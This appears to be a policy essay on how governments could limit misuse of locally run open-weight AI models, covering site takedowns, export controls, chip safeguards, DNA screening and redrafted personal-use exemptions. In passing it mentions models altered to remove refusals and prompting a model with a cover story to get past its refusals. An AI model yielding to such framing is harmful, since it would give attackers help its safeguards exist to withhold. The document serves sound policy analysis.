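Once a developer has published a model, rules can still apply to the sites that distribute it. A site can delete a file, block new uploads of it and close the accounts of people who keep posting it. These measures affect the many users who would take whatever is easiest to find, and they do little harm to other users if the banned files have few lawful uses. They don't affect copies already on private computers.

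Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that learns it is hosting an illegal file must remove it promptly or risk liability, but another law has to make the file illegal. Once in force, Britain's offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images would make certain image models illegal. There is no comparable general ban on language models that don't refuse harmful requests.

Sites sometimes restrict models without being legally required to. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. A rule that binds every large site would close that route, but users could still turn to foreign sites or exchange models directly.

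American plans for hosts have focused on Chinese models. Last year, according to Axios, the Trump administration considered letting US companies host them only if the companies could guarantee their security and accept liability for any resulting breach. Officials also weighed putting the developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American dealings with them without a government licence. Lawfare reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has called sanctions "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. Its recommendations include finding out which models are running.

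These plans are mainly about Chinese influence and the security of American businesses. They would take GLM-5.3 off company servers but leave it on the workstation of anyone who had downloaded it.

Cloud companies can check who rents a machine and can act when a victim traces an attack to it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that they verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The rule would not cover an American who rents a server for a private project. Extending identity checks to everyone would take away lawful customers' anonymity, but would not require anyone to read their prompts. The checks would affect people who need a model too large for a home computer, so they would help against advanced hacking but hardly at all against abuse images or scam letters. A determined customer could avoid them by renting abroad, using a stolen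 identity or buying a workstation.

The International Center for Law & Economics thinks that policymakers overrate control of computing power, and underrate cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

### Export controls

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it transfers a technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed one on two of Anthropic's models, covering any foreign person inside or outside the country. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. The order was crude but effective because Anthropic could switch the models off. Khawam argues that developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights, and that export controls can then work only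 at the right chokepoints.

A government could treat publishing model weights online as an export, since foreigners can download them. The Biden administration excluded published weights from its January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, promising a replacement (Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models would force developers to identify every recipient, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. The last objection is the most serious for private use, because an export rule on American weights does not stop an American from downloading them.

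Controls on chips act earlier and less directly. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they may train strong models later, and private users everywhere then get the weights later. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-executed controls on chips and related parts delay China's ability to train frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models by using its computing power more efficiently. These claims can both be true, since a control may delay a model without preventing it, but nobody can measure the delay directly.

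Controls can also push people towards local models. Another Lawfare article describes the loss of trust after the June order. It notes that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Some customers who follow that advice will leave a service whose provider could have noticed misuse.

China may now have more influence than any Western government over which AI models private individuals can download. On 16 October, its ministries of commerce and of science and technology published draft export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, and took comments until 15 November. The news report *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft would apply to transfers of the underlying technology but not to foreign customers' use of Chinese apps and online services.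 Open-source releases would get automatic licences. The report also says that an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use.

An automatic licence doesn't block anything, but requiring developers to register lets officials know what is coming and gives them a procedure they could later tighten. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, and infers that it did not see GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, since it already watches the platforms they would need, but thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might. Chinese developers told observers at a Shanghai conference in July that they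 felt no official pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cautions that this consensus may not last.

MacCarthy would try to influence that decision through talks with China, and would require any model sold in the United States to pass an American safety review. This requirement gives commercial developers a reason to comply, but gives none to a volunteer who posts an altered copy for free.

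### Controls built into hardware

Some proposals would build controls into chips, which could report their location, stop working without a periodically renewed licence, or be blocked from joining a large cluster. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. These ideas mainly concern smuggling and large data centres, and a location check would not flag a gaming card used in its owner's home.

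To limit private misuse, a chip would have to detect what it was computing. From 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards that detected a single task, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and ran it at about half speed so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Within weeks of the first such card's release, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had a tool that removed it completely on most cards.

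AI misuse would be much harder to recognise than mining. A model performs the same kinds of multiplication whether it is writing an exploit or a poem, so the chip could measure the amount of computation but not its purpose. A limit on the amount would affect gamers, film editors and scientists. It would also apply only to new hardware, while tens of millions of existing cards kept working.

Gomes supports chip safeguards as an imperfect barrier. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Nvidia has a commercial interest, but its concern is reasonable, particularly for a mechanism that can disable other people's computers.

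### Barriers at the point of harm

The remaining rules protect whatever a model's user might attack, rather than restrict the model itself. They work whether the attacker uses a local model, a hosted model or a textbook, so regulators don't need to know which.

For biology, the best developed barrier is screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies, which can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check the customer before shipping. Few private individuals order DNA, so the burden on lawful users is small, mostly occasional delays and questions for researchers. Like the rules for explosives precursors, screening applies to a physical good whose seller can refuse the sale.

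The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders has to be updated as AI models improve. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After they worked with the suppliers on an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work. The larger gap is that some suppliers don't screen at all, though many large companies do so voluntarily. An American policy of 2024 tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen, but an order of May 2025 sent it back for revision. The European Commission proposed making screening mandatory in December 2025. Mandatory screening has support on both sides of the debate over open-weight models. The AI Action Plan, which encourages such models, also recommends it for federally funded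 institutions.

The equivalent in cyber security is faster patching. Suppose a software maker publishes the code of a fix on Monday, an attacker uses a model to turn it into an exploit by Wednesday, and the update reaches users the following Wednesday. Those users are exposed for a week. If the maker had released the code and the update together, only people who were slow to install the update would have been at risk. Makers of browsers and operating systems can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it without knowing anything about the attacker.

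In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software flaws, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) mentions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) goes further. From September 2026 it requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 it requires them to supply security updates. Hurried updates can break things for ordinary users. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Updates also can't protect a hospital machine that its maker has stopped supporting.

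Banks can do something similar for fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. This gives both firms a reason to question unusual transfers, whether a person or a model wrote the message that deceived the victim, though it sometimes delays honest customers' payments.

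These barriers fail when someone can do harm without using anyone else's system. Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but this doesn't affect images that their maker keeps at home.

### Four ways to redraw the exemption

Legislators could combine any of these rules with a narrower personal use exemption. The four versions below are suggestions, although other laws contain similar provisions. Each sets out only who loses the exemption, and under the current AI Act a person who lost it would take on deployers' duties that have little to do with hacking. The discussion below therefore assumes that the legislature also adds a duty to keep safeguards in place and to answer an authority's questions.

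Two people can serve as test cases. A novelist runs an altered 30-billion-parameter model on her gaming card because the original won't write violent scenes. A man plans to use an altered copy of GLM-5.3 Flash, running on a workstation, to break into company networks. Both downloaded their copies from a volunteer.

| The exemption | The novelist | The man planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ends when the activity affects others | Stays exempt | Exempt until he begins the attack |
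| Excludes altering a model to remove safeguards | Stays exempt, because somebody else altered it | Stays exempt for the same reason |
| Excludes sharing such a model | Stays exempt, but may lose her source | Stays exempt, but may lose his source |
| Covers only models below a capability threshold | Exempt for now | Loses the exemption |
| Requires a licence | Must apply | Breaks the rule unless he obtains one |

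A personal use exemption that ends when the use affects other people works well for the novelist. It adds almost no protection against the attacker, who has already committed a crime by the time he affects anyone. It is mainly useful against conduct that harms someone without being criminal, such as making an intimate deepfake in a country that punishes only publication. A legislature could end the exemption earlier, when effects on others become likely, but people would then have to judge their own intentions to know whether they were exempt.

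The two halves of the second version deserve different answers. If altering a model ends the exemption, whether a user keeps it depends on who did the fine-tuning, which has little to do with danger. The novelist would lose it if she had removed the refusals herself, and so would someone who accidentally weakened them while training a model on her dialect. The attacker would keep it by downloading a model that someone else had altered, or by prompting an unaltered model with a cover story.

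The limit is better placed on sharing, which happens in public, usually through an account on a website. One upload can supply thousands of people. Most uncensored models are copies of a few thousand originals, so the number of sharers to deal with is manageable. The AI Act doesn't cover most of them now, so a new duty would have to name them directly. It would burden safety researchers, who exchange altered models for testing, and the novelist might have to use a more restrictive model. Some volunteers would move to foreign sites or use false names. Even so, the duty would cover the person who supplied the attacker, and officials could enforce it without entering anyone's home.

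In December 2026, a capability threshold clearly separates the two cases, since his model is far stronger than hers. An authority could publish a list of covered models so that users wouldn't have to test their own, though an altered copy under another name might not be on it. But ordinary home computers could soon run models above the threshold. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Epoch AI once estimated that models that run on gaming cards trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months in general ability. If the same lag applies to hacking, a card like the novelist's could run a model that matches Mythos Preview sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. Legislators would then have to either raise the threshold, which would exempt the abilities they were worried about, or regulate millions of people with gaming computers.

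A licence requirement would mainly burden people like a novelist, who would have to fill in forms, pay a fee and explain to an official why she wants a model that writes violent scenes. An attacker could ignore the requirement, or apply with a clean record and a plausible hobby. The benefit would come if police searched an unlicensed attacker's computer for another reason, because they could charge him with unlicensed use without proving what he planned. They could also charge a novelist who had never heard of the rule. A later government could misuse the register of licence holders.
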